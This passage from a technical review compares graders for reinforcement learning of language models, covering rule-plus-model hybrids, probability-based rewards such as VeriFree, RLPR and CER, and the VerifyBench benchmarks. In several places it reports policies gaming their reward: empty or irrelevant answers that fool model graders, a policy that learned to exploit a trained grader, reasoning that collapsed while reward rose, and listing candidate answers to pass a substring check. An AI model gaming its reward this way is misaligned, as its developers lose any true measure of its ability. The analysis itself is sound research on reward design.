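Some of its training examples were real rejected answers from the audit, which language models had labeled correct or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the others by changing the formatting, rounding or algebraic form of correct answers, and language models checked whether each variant was still correct. This produced 638,000 examples, from which the team drew 159,000, half correct and half wrong.

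The team also trained a version that writes out an analysis before its verdict. It produced policies of similar quality, but training took 53.7 hours with it and 18.7 hours without the written analysis. The team chose the faster version, which added only 6% to the time of a training step. Huang and colleagues' hybrid, whose model reasons in writing, added 25.7% to training time. Both hybrids improved the trained policy's average accuracy by two to three points over rules alone.

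Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported the false positive rate of the TinyV model. There is reason to expect it to be lenient, because its instructions describe the task as identifying false negatives and half of its training examples were correct answers. On a question that the policy usually fails, only a few percent of the rejected answers may be correct, so a grader trained on such a high share of correct answers could accept too many. Its training data also consisted of attempts at the problems and reworded answers, with no text meant to fool a grader.

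### Every wrong answer reaches the model

The second half of the formula shows that putting rules first does little to stop the model from accepting wrong answers. Rules accept almost no wrong answers, so $F_{\text{rule}}$ is close to zero and $F$ almost equals $F_{\text{model}}$. Almost every wrong answer fails the rules and goes on to the model, which accepts the same ones it would accept alone. A hybrid of the two checkers in Cai and colleagues' test would still accept 33.6% of wrong answers.

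The effect on precision again depends on how often the policy answers correctly. Suppose the rules accept 86% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the model accepts 62% of the correct answers it receives and 5% of the wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the rules accept 430. The model receives the other 570 and accepts 43 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so overall precision is 95%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are correct, the rules accept 86, and the model accepts about 9 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. Overall precision drops to 68%, and more than four-fifths of the answers the model accepts are wrong.

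Exploit patterns, the empty or irrelevant answers that a grader accepts as correct, also reach the model. A single bracket doesn't match any reference, so the rules reject it and pass it to the model. The rules can accept correct answers that the model might wrongly reject, but they can't stop the model from accepting wrong ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, a policy learned to fool the model in a hybrid grader. A discriminative grader in the second stage resists such answers much better, but that protection comes from the choice of model, not from the rules.

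Tao and colleagues limit the damage by reducing the second model's influence on the reward. Their rules divide the answers to a question into accepted and rejected, and a reward model that doesn't see the reference answer then ranks the answers within each group. Rejected answers receive rewards between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and accepted ones between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small, a rejected answer can never receive more than an accepted one, however highly the reward model ranks it. However, a correct answer also stays in the lower range if the rules reject it for its unexpected format.

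The safeguard also disappears when the rules reject every answer to a question. As with soft rewards, GRPO magnifies the tiny differences in reward that remain. On these questions, which are the hardest, the reward model's scores alone determine which answers the policy is trained to imitate.

*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for olympiad-level problem solving, uses rules followed by a model to score systems on its leaderboard, but only the rules to supply training rewards. In a test on 6,720 answers to parts of problems, the rules accepted 739 and the model accepted another 1,753. If all of those acceptances are right, the rules alone find only 30% of the correct answers. Training leaves out the model despite this loss in order to keep the reward precise.

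### Where rules settle enough answers

Advocates of general graders reply that outside mathematics, rules settle too few answers to matter. The comparison by Ma and colleagues supports them, since rules accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini had judged correct. A hybrid in that setting would send the model more than three-quarters of the correct answers and all the wrong ones, so it would save few model calls and most of its errors would be the model's. Even on StudyBench's technical problems, 89% of the answers went on to the second stage.

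This is a good argument against relying on rules for safety, but not against including them. A well-built rule takes almost no compute to run, and the model can't mistakenly reject a correct answer that the rule has already accepted.

How much the rules contribute depends on the form of the answer as well as the subject. They work best on single numbers and multiple-choice letters. If a training set contains only those, a well-configured program wrongly rejects few correct answers, and adding a model mainly adds false positives. Huang and colleagues likewise advise using rules alone where their precision and recall are both high, and a hybrid elsewhere.

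Rule-based checkers have mixed results on mathematics with longer answers. In Xin's test, the default configuration of Math-Verify accepted every unreduced fraction but rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets and intervals. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examines answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. In a sample of 168 cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed, human reviewers found o3 right in 94%. This shows that a strong model's verdict is usually the better one when the two disagree, but not how often they disagree.

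A small grader may not have the same advantage. On the hard-to-check problems that Tao and colleagues used, General-Verifier accepted 49.5% of the correct answers. One version of Math-Verify accepted 38.6%, but another accepted 68.4%, with no false positives. The problems had been chosen from those on which Prime Verifier rejects correct answers, so the comparison should have favoured the model. For hard-to-check answers, it makes sense to fix the rules first and then send what they still reject to a strong model.

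In general science, the checkers' recall was between 35% and 58%, so the model has to accept the correct answers they miss, about half or more of the total, and its quality matters more than that of the rules. When the answer is a sentence about law or history, a rule can accept little beyond a near-verbatim copy of the reference, so the advocates of general graders are right that the model is in effect the whole grader.

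## The case for training without a grader

A model's weaknesses as a grader matter more when it must do all the grading on free-form answers. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) make three objections to using a model grader in training: the grader must be strong, optimising its verdicts invites reward hacking, and it takes up memory and computing time throughout the run. Their method, VeriFree, instead takes the reward from the policy itself, using the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after writing its reasoning.

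### The probability of the reference as a reward

In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning and stops where its answer would begin. A program inserts the reference answer there and runs the policy once over the whole text. This single pass gives the probability of each token in the reference. If $q$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $a^*$ the reference and $\pi$ the policy, the reward is

$$R = \pi(a^* \mid q, z) = \prod_t \pi(a^*_t \mid q, z, a^*_{<t})$$

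The formula follows from ordinary RLVR with exact string matching. There, the policy would sample an answer $a$ after its reasoning and earn 1 if $a = a^*$. Averaged over all the answers it might sample, that reward is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid q, z)\, \mathbb{1}[a = a^*] = \pi(a^* \mid q, z)$$

If only one string is correct, VeriFree has the same expected update as exact matching. It computes the average reward directly instead of sampling an answer, which removes a source of randomness, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this never makes the update noisier.

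The table applies the method to the earlier train question, with invented probabilities and "3 hours" treated as two tokens. The last two columns are for RLPR, a later variant.

| Reasoning | "3" | "hours" after "3" | VeriFree reward | Mean probability | RLPR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concludes 3 hours | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Correct, concludes 180 minutes | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
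| Divides 80 by 240, concludes 0.33 hours | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.46 | 0 |

VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward, which gives advantages of +0.62, −0.19 and −0.43. This makes the wrong reasoning less likely, but it also makes the correct reasoning that gives its result in minutes less likely.

The update also trains the policy to write the reference answer after each line of reasoning, weighted by the reward. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, always give this part full weight. Suppose the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples, but the reference answer is 6. With full weight, the policy learns to write 6 anyway. VeriFree gives this pair little weight because 6 was improbable after that reasoning.

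### Three changes to the formula

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product of token probabilities with their mean. Let $m(a)$ be the mean probability of the tokens of answer $a$ after the reasoning, and $m_0(a^*)$ the mean for the reference without any reasoning. The reward is

$$R = \text{clip}\big(m(a^*) - m_0(a^*),\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

A single improbable token, such as a synonym the policy would not have chosen, can bring a product of token probabilities close to zero. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. The subtraction removes credit for words that are easy to predict anyway. In the table, $m_0$ is 0.50. Without the subtraction, the wrong reasoning would earn 0.46, nearly all of it because "hours" is a likely word after "3".

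RLPR also drops questions on which all attempts earn similar rewards. Yu and colleagues tested each change by removing it. Accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 52.7% without the subtraction, and to 33.5% when the product replaced the mean.

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring the policy's own answer $a$ back into the calculation. Their reward, CER, uses several lines of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_M$ that the policy has sampled for the same question:

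$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid q, z_j)\, \pi(a^* \mid q, z_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid q, z_j)}$$

This is the average probability of the reference, with each line of reasoning weighted by how likely it is to produce $a$. One example in the paper asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference is "No". Suppose the policy gives "No" probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01 after three lines of reasoning. If it gives "Quantum physics is not deterministic" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0, that answer's reward is (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.54, although it shares no words with the reference. If it gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9, the reward for "Yes" is about 0.02.

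CER also gives partial credit. On a counting problem whose correct answer is 14, 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost nothing. Partial credit here rewards a wrong count, although Xiao and colleagues present it as an advantage.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that RLPR teaches the policy to repeat the reference's wording. They keep the mean probability and add a bonus if the policy's own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. With their default settings, the reward is

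$$R = 0.99\, m(a^*) + 0.01\, \Delta \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\Delta \le m(a^*)/10\big], \qquad \Delta = \max\big(m(a^*) - m(a),\, 0\big)$$

The bonus is based on the idea that two answers with similar probabilities after the same reasoning probably mean the same thing. But after indecisive reasoning, opposite answers such as "increases" and "decreases" could both have a probability near 0.45. The bonus is also at most 0.001, so it can matter only when the attempts' rewards are otherwise almost equal and group normalisation magnifies the difference.

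### Comparisons with grader-trained models

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' collection, once with VeriFree and once with General-Verifier as the grader. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree scored 46.9% against General-Verifier's 47.0% at 1.7 billion parameters, 63.5% against 63.0% at 4 billion, and 67.2% against 65.9% at 8 billion. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The grader was not the only difference, because the General-Verifier runs also had format and length penalties in the reward and used a somewhat different training algorithm.

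The most quoted result is from *RLPR*, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. General-Reasoner, which Ma and colleagues trained with the grader General-Verifier, averaged 52.0%. Two benchmarks, TheoremQA and Minerva (a set of quantitative science problems), account for more than 70% of RLPR's 1.6-point lead. Yu and colleagues trained RLPR on 77,000 non-mathematical questions they had filtered with GPT-4.1, and they don't report retraining General-Reasoner on them. Their own run with rule-based rewards on general data also beat General-Reasoner, scoring 52.6%. *DARL* reprints the same General-Reasoner scores and adds seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing, on which DARL averaged 46.5 and General-Reasoner 37.4. However, five of General-Reasoner's seven scores on the added benchmarks are identical to those listed for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which suggests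 a copying error.

Xiao and colleagues provide the best-matched comparison. They trained with each reward on the same data, either 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics or 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, four of them in mathematics.

| Reward | 4B, general data | 8B, general data | 4B, mathematics | 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
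| None (base model) | 30.8% | 38.9% | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Rules | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| General-Verifier | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| CER | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Rules and CER averaged | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

CER beat General-Verifier in all four settings, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, while VeriFree lost to it in all four. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree trailed by 5.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, although Zhou and colleagues had found it slightly ahead with the same base model. Zhou and colleagues' result may differ because they trained only on short reference answers. A lead of a point or two in a test run by a method's own developers is weak evidence that graders are unnecessary.

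All these comparisons use General-Verifier as the grader, and a stronger grader might have trained better policies. Aggarwal and colleagues found that General-Verifier's agreement rate on answers such as equations and sets was below 90%, mainly because of low recall, while the ordinary model Qwen3-4B reached 92.26%.

Yu and colleagues also tested directly how well each reward ranked correct responses above wrong ones, using people's labels for eight responses to each of 50 general questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rules scored 0.61, General-Verifier 0.69 and the mean probability about 0.90. Even the probabilities from a model with 0.5 billion parameters ranked responses better than General-Verifier did. The measure somewhat favours continuous scores, since a yes-or-no verdict leaves many responses tied.

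The evidence that dropping the grader saves computing time is weaker. In Xiao and colleagues' runs on four H100 GPUs, training took 57.5 hours with General-Verifier, 58.7 with VeriFree and 67.4 with CER in its most accurate form. Calculating CER from four lines of reasoning instead of 16 cut the time to 55.6 hours but lowered average accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%. Dropping the grader still saves memory, though a 1.5-billion-parameter grader is small beside an 8-billion-parameter policy.

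### Correct answers in other words

Gupta and Joshi say that VeriFree avoids the false positives of model graders but introduces the false negatives of exact matching, such as the "180 minutes" row in the example. Zhou and colleagues reply that one reference per question is enough in practice. They tested this by having an 8-billion-parameter model write further answers to about 12,000 mathematics problems, keeping those that Math-Verify accepted, and training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without them. The extra answers helped slightly, and they call the issue a minor limitation.

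The test was easy because mathematical answers vary less in wording than answers in law or biology, and Math-Verify had to recognise every variant the team added. The policy can also learn from the updates to phrase its conclusions like the references. That works if the references follow a predictable style, but the policy cannot learn from training whether a particular question's author wrote "No" or a full sentence.

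CER deals with the problem more directly. In the quantum physics example, the policy gave 16 answers in ten different wordings, and all of them earned a positive reward. But CER rewards a rewording only to the extent that the policy still gives the reference's own wording some probability. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER reward equals the probability of an exact match, so a policy that always answered in full sentences and never with "No" would earn nothing.

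*DARL* used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to reword the references, and a manual check of 2,000 rewordings found all of them valid. The DARL policy gave both the rewordings and the original references a higher probability than the RLPR policy did, so the result doesn't show a gain in variety specifically.

DARL's accuracy gains are hard to attribute to the bonus. On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning benchmarks and RLPR averaged 50.0%, but nearly all the difference came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On Llama 3.1 8B, DARL averaged 38.2% and RLPR 38.1%. DARL beat RLPR by an average of 9.8 points on three tests of logic, code and writing, but Huang, Lin and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus that was only 3.5 points behind DARL.

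### Long references and long reasoning

A product of probabilities shrinks with every token. If each token of a 50-token reference has a probability of 0.9, the whole reference has a probability of about 0.005. VeriFree doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its updates shrink too. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on references shorter than seven tokens. Even "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", the reference answer to the earlier chemistry question, would probably exceed that limit.

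*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta, tested what happens without the limit by training two 3-billion-parameter models with several probability rewards. On mathematics problems with short answers, every variant roughly matched or beat a binary reward. On 50,000 long proofs, the Llama model learned almost nothing from VeriFree's reward. Its average log-probability for a reference token went from −1.287 before training to −1.286 after.

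Rewarding either the mean probability, RLPR's central idea, or the logarithm of the probability raised the likelihood of the proofs. But the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, including formatting, and the result was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the references without reasoning first. Penalties that preserved the reasoning made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO, a related method, beat fine-tuning on long answers after training for about ten times as long.

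The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another approach to long references, Direct Reasoning Optimization, which gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between attempts. This should reduce the influence of words that are easy to predict whatever the reasoning.

*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a separate problem with long reasoning. On two benchmarks, as the reasoning grew longer, the rewards for attempts with right and wrong answers moved closer together, and the spread within each group shrank. GRPO then amplifies differences that carry little information about which attempt is better. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' earlier finding of almost no correlation between reward and response length, because the average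 reward can stay the same while the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks.

Kao and colleagues' remedy skips many of the questions the policy is most uncertain about. It also penalises longer attempts when all the attempts in a group are long and earn nearly equal rewards. On Qwen3-4B, the remedy raised RLPR's average from 56.2% to 58.0%. But accuracy fell by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, possibly because some of them need the long reasoning that the penalty discourages.

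### Raising the probability without better reasoning

Under VeriFree and RLPR, the policy can't hack the reward with an empty or irrelevant answer, because the reward doesn't depend on the answer the policy would have written. The policy can influence the reward only through its reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to the reference answer.

Those probabilities can still rise when the reasoning hasn't improved. In the collapse on long proofs, for example, the reward went up while the reasoning disappeared. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning already went with a higher log-probability of the reference before training, so the policy was rewarded for writing less from the start. They tested the plain mean, without RLPR's subtraction. The subtraction might help, since reasoning that adds nothing to the reference's probability would get zero reward.

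Whether a policy benefits from hedging depends on the reward formula. Suppose it can't decide between two equally likely one-token answers. With VeriFree's reward, it averages 0.5 whether its reasoning leaves both answers at a probability of 0.5 or commits to one at 0.99 and leaves the other at 0.01. With a log-probability reward, hedging gets −0.69, while committing averages about −2.3. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results fit this difference. On DeepScaleR, Llama trained with log-probability rewards answered 32.4% of problems correctly when it always chose its most likely token, but only 18.0% when it sampled from its probabilities. When trained with a binary reward, it scored about 28.5% either way.

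## How much accuracy a general grader adds

A grader can raise a policy's accuracy by rewarding correct answers that rule-based checks would reject, and by making training possible in subjects where those checks reject nearly everything. Papers tend to report both effects alongside the grader's score on a static test, but that score does not reliably predict how well a policy will learn from the grader.

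### Agreement with a trusted judge

In the comparison with Gemini's verdicts, General-Verifier accepted 78.7% of the answers and rule-based grading accepted 22.2%. The comparison could reveal only correct answers that the graders missed, not wrong answers they accepted.

Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They gave each grader the mathematics answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, and compared the grader's verdicts with GPT-4o's. The table shows averages over four datasets.

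| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | 44% |
| Untrained 7B reasoning model | 79% | 59% |
| Huang and colleagues' own 1.5B grader | 73% | 62% |
| xVerify, 3B (discriminative) | 90% | 78% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | 90% | 86% |

General-Verifier did best on answers that are hard to judge, even against larger models. Random guessing had a precision of about 17%, so about 17% of these answers were correct. Of 1,000 such answers, General-Verifier would accept about 146 of the 170 correct ones and 16 of the 830 wrong ones, a false positive rate of about 2%. This is a good result, but it covers only mathematics.

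### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two unrelated teams each released a benchmark named VerifyBench in 2025. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) published theirs, subtitled *Benchmarking Reference-based Reward Systems for Large Language Models*, in May. Li and colleagues published theirs, which covers university and competition science, in July.

Yan and colleagues drew questions from 41 public sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and had 22 models answer them. At least two people labelled each response. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, whose answers are split equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and text. Each question has one correct and one wrong response, so a grader that accepts everything scores 50%.

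VerifyBench-Hard, the harder set, consists of 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two. People judged only 291 correct, so a grader that rejects everything would be 70.9% accurate.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran General-Verifier on both sets in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. It scored 67.7% on the standard set, barely above the 67.0% for Math-Verify's rules, and 50.2% on the hard set. The Tencent grader scored 95.0% on the standard set and 82.5% on the hard set.

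Zhao and colleagues also report macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for correct responses and another for wrong ones, then averages the two. Macro F1, accuracy and the known proportions of correct and wrong responses together determine how many of each a grader accepted. The last two columns give the result for VerifyBench-Hard.

| Grader | Accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted |
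|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify rules | 76.0% | 22% | 2% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 67.7% | 87% | 40% |
| General-Verifier | 50.2% | 65% | 56% |
| Tencent grader | 82.5% | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 53% | 3% |

The rules beat General-Verifier here mostly because they rejected almost every response. General-Verifier accepted wrong responses nearly as often as correct ones. On the standard set, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of either 25% or 40%, far above the 2% in Huang and colleagues' test.

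Scores on the hard set also depend heavily on the test set-up. Yan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 72.6% and the Tencent grader at 72.2%, more than ten points below Zhao and colleagues' figures for the same models, while the rules scored 76.0% in both papers. A difference of a few points between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one grader is more accurate than another.

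Li and colleagues collected 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, had one reasoning model answer them, and had experts label the responses. They compared specialised graders (models trained to grade) with ordinary language models. The table shows results when each grader read the whole response and could reason at length before giving a verdict.

| Grader | Trained to grade | Accuracy | Recall |
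|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 9B | yes | 90.9% | 88.7% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | yes | 79.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 91.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 82.4% | 75.9% |

The choice of model seems to matter more than whether it was trained to grade. Li and colleagues conclude that specialised graders are more accurate but miss more correct answers, while ordinary models miss fewer but are less reliable. This fits xVerify, a specialised grader that accepted only 65% of the correct mathematics answers. It doesn't fit General-Verifier, a specialised grader with high recall and low accuracy, or Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model that did well on both measures.

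The comparison also favoured xVerify, because every grader received the prompt written for it.

### Short answers and full responses

Input format probably explains much of General-Verifier's uneven results. Ma and colleagues built it for short extracted answers, and Huang and colleagues tested it on them. Both VerifyBench benchmarks contain whole responses, and Zhao and colleagues' prompt for General-Verifier puts the response under the heading "Student Answer". The grader then has to find the final answer within reasoning meant to justify it.

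The errors fit this explanation. General-Verifier accepted about 2% of wrong answers when it was given only the extracted answer. When it was given the whole response, it accepted at least a quarter of wrong answers on Yan and colleagues' standard set and, judging from its accuracy and recall, nearly a third on Li and colleagues' benchmark.

Li and colleagues also tested graders on the same questions with extracted answers and with whole responses, and the longer input harmed some graders but not others. Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter grader had a recall of 94.0% with extracted answers and 86.4% with whole responses. The accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter xVerify, which was limited to a very short output, rose slightly with whole responses, from 89.1% to 91.0%.

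General-Verifier's small size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the equally small, untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 84.0% on the standard VerifyBench when prompted to compare only the final answers. Training on short answers may have left General-Verifier worse at reading long ones.

However, format can't explain everything. Half the answers in Yan and colleagues' standard set are letters or text, whereas Huang and colleagues tested mathematics. The hard set also contains only cases on which strong models disagree.

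Zhao and colleagues also compared graders on more typical material, 2,500 responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to questions from five benchmarks. Kappa with GPT-4o was 0.72 for General-Verifier and 0.91 for the Tencent grader. On 500 human-labelled responses from this set, the figures were 0.70 and 0.91. Su and colleagues, who built the Tencent grader, also created one of the five benchmarks, which may have helped their grader. The grader's prompt was written for the end of a solution rather than an extracted answer.

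These results are a strong reason not to give General-Verifier whole responses, but they are weaker evidence about training runs in which a program first extracts the answer.

### Policies trained with graders and with rules

Isolating a grader's effect on the policy requires changing the reward while keeping the model, data and algorithm the same. Ma and colleagues did this by training Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each of two graders, General-Verifier and Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B trained with the Hugging Face rules alone against the same model trained with a hybrid, which also ran General-Verifier on answers the rules rejected. The table's first four rows come from Ma and colleagues and the last three from Huang and colleagues.

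| Test | Before training | Rules | With General-Verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 2.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3% | 37.9% | 39.4% | 1.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4% | 30.1% | 30.5% | 0.4 |
| Mathematics, seven tests | 40.3% | 50.0% | 50.4% | 0.4 |
| Mathematics, six tests (DeepScaleR data) | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% | 2.0 |
| Mathematics, six tests (Skywork-OR1 data) | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 1.9 |
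| GPQA-Diamond (WebInstruct-verified data) | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 3.6 |

The policy trained with General-Verifier did better in every row, but training with rules alone produced most of the improvement. On MMLU-Pro, training with rules raised the score by 6.5 points, and training with the grader raised it by 8.5. The rules achieved three-quarters of the grader's gain there and roughly nine-tenths or more on Ma and colleagues' other tests, even though they had missed most of the correct answers in the static test. One likely reason is that the policy learned to write its answers in a form the rules accept.

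The grader's advantage may grow with longer training. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the rule-trained policy stopped improving on MMLU-Pro at about step 60, while the grader-trained policy was still improving at step 120. Their full run with General-Verifier on the same model lasted up to 400 steps and reached 62.8%, but they did not train a policy with rules for that long to compare. Huang and colleagues found that the gap they measured in mathematics did not close with more compute.

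Some of these differences are too small to trust individually. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.5 points is three questions and 3.6 points is seven. The two teams also report different scores for the same untrained Qwen2.5-7B on this test, 29.3% and 36.4%, a larger difference than any in the table's last column. The 2.0-point difference on MMLU-Pro is more reliable because that test has about 12,000 questions. It is also multiple choice, so its scoring doesn't depend on a lenient judge. Still, each figure comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run.

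A better grader didn't always train a better policy. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on the DeepScaleR data, the highest-scoring policy, at 57.3%, was trained with a hybrid grader whose second stage was the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. That grader had lower recall than the hybrid with General-Verifier, which trained a policy that scored 57.0%. Over half of the 2.3-point gain over rule-based grading came from two of the six tests, AIME 2024 and Minerva.

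The grader that Huang and colleagues trained led to even worse results. It was more accurate than the ordinary model on the static test, but the policies trained with it scored 55.6% on the DeepScaleR data, 55.5% on Skywork-OR1 and 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond. The last two scores are well below those from rule-based grading, and in all three runs the policy learned to exploit the grader.

Xiao and colleagues' 2026 comparison, mostly on mathematics benchmarks, is a partial replication with newer base models. General-Verifier matched rules on general data and scored one or two points lower on mathematics data. These experiments suggest a gain of zero to four points over a competent rule-based checker, with larger gains on science questions and in hybrids that combine rules with an LLM grader.

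### The Tencent comparison

Su and colleagues report larger gains. With the REINFORCE algorithm and binary rewards, their policy scored 27.3% on the multi-subject questions when trained with the Tencent grader and 24.2% when trained with rules, a lead of 3.1 points. The lead was 4.1 points with the REINFORCE++ algorithm and 1.8 with RLOO. In mathematics, the leads ranged from 4.5 to 5.5 points. Using soft rewards from the grader with REINFORCE raised the multi-subject score to 31.2%, but the rules score of 24.2% came from binary rewards, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the grader.

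The multi-subject test requires free-form answers in law, economics, medicine and other fields, so it represents the tasks a general grader is meant for better than a multiple-choice test does. The policy trained with the grader led in each of five subject groups, including the humanities, under all three algorithms. Su and colleagues also trained and tested policies on two datasets that the grader had not been trained on. The grader's policy led by about ten points on each, with 39.8% against 29.4% on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% against 33.9% on WebInstruct.

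They then increased the amount of training data, using RLOO and binary rewards.

| Training questions | Multi-subject, rules | Multi-subject, grader | Mathematics, rules | Mathematics, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |

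On the multi-subject questions, the gap grew from 4.6 to 18.1 points, mainly because the rule-trained policy got worse. It finished less than two points above the untrained model's 15.0%. Su and colleagues read this as evidence that model-based rewards scale better than rules.

Su and colleagues' rule is a poor representative of rules in general. It only checks whether the policy's answer contains the reference string, so it rejects correct paraphrases and can accept wrong answers that contain the right words. If the reference is "monopoly", an answer that lists monopoly, oligopoly and perfect competition would pass. A policy could learn to list several candidates, and a stricter judge would then fail it on the test. Su and colleagues don't establish why the scores fell, but listing candidates would explain a decline better than rejected paraphrases, which should slow learning rather than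 reverse it. Huang and colleagues saw no such collapse with the Hugging Face rules.

The test scores may also favor the grader-trained policy over the rule-trained one, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both taught the Tencent grader and judged the test answers. If Qwen tends to accept vague answers, the grader learns the same leniency, the policy trained with it learns to answer vaguely, and Qwen marks those answers as correct on the test.

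Su and colleagues cite the teacher's high agreement with GPT-4o in their defence. Zhao and colleagues, who include three of the Tencent grader's developers, also checked the teacher against human labels and found a kappa of 0.88. The teacher is therefore a reasonable judge of ordinary answers.

Scoring error is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of ten or 18 points, but it could account for part of a gap of three. If a judge accepts about 27% of answers, a kappa of 0.88 still allows disagreement on nearly 5% of all answers. Random disagreements would affect both policies about equally, but leniency shared by the teacher and the grader trained from it would favour the policy trained with that grader. Agreement on an ordinary model's answers also may not carry over to answers from a policy that has trained against the grader. Having people label both policies' final answers would test this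 directly.

### The effect of broader training data

General-Reasoner's main gains combine the effects of the grader and a new dataset. To measure the effect of the data, Ma and colleagues trained some models on all subjects and others on only the mathematics questions.

| Model and training data | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 47.7% | 29.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
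| 7B, mathematics only | 56.9% | 32.8% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| 7B, all subjects | 58.9% | 34.3% | 34.2% | 48.5% |
| 14B, before training | 53.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| 14B, mathematics only | 64.8% | 38.9% | 35.6% | 48.6% |
| 14B, all subjects | 66.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% | 53.9% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone produced 9.2 of the smaller model's 11.2-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Broader data mattered more on SuperGPQA, where it added 4.4 points to the smaller model and 3.9 to the larger. Switching from rule-based grading to General-Verifier added 0.4 points on that test.

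The GPQA-Diamond figures are less certain, because the paper elsewhere gives 38.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all subjects, 4.5 points more than in this comparison. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the smaller model and rose by 5.3 for the larger.

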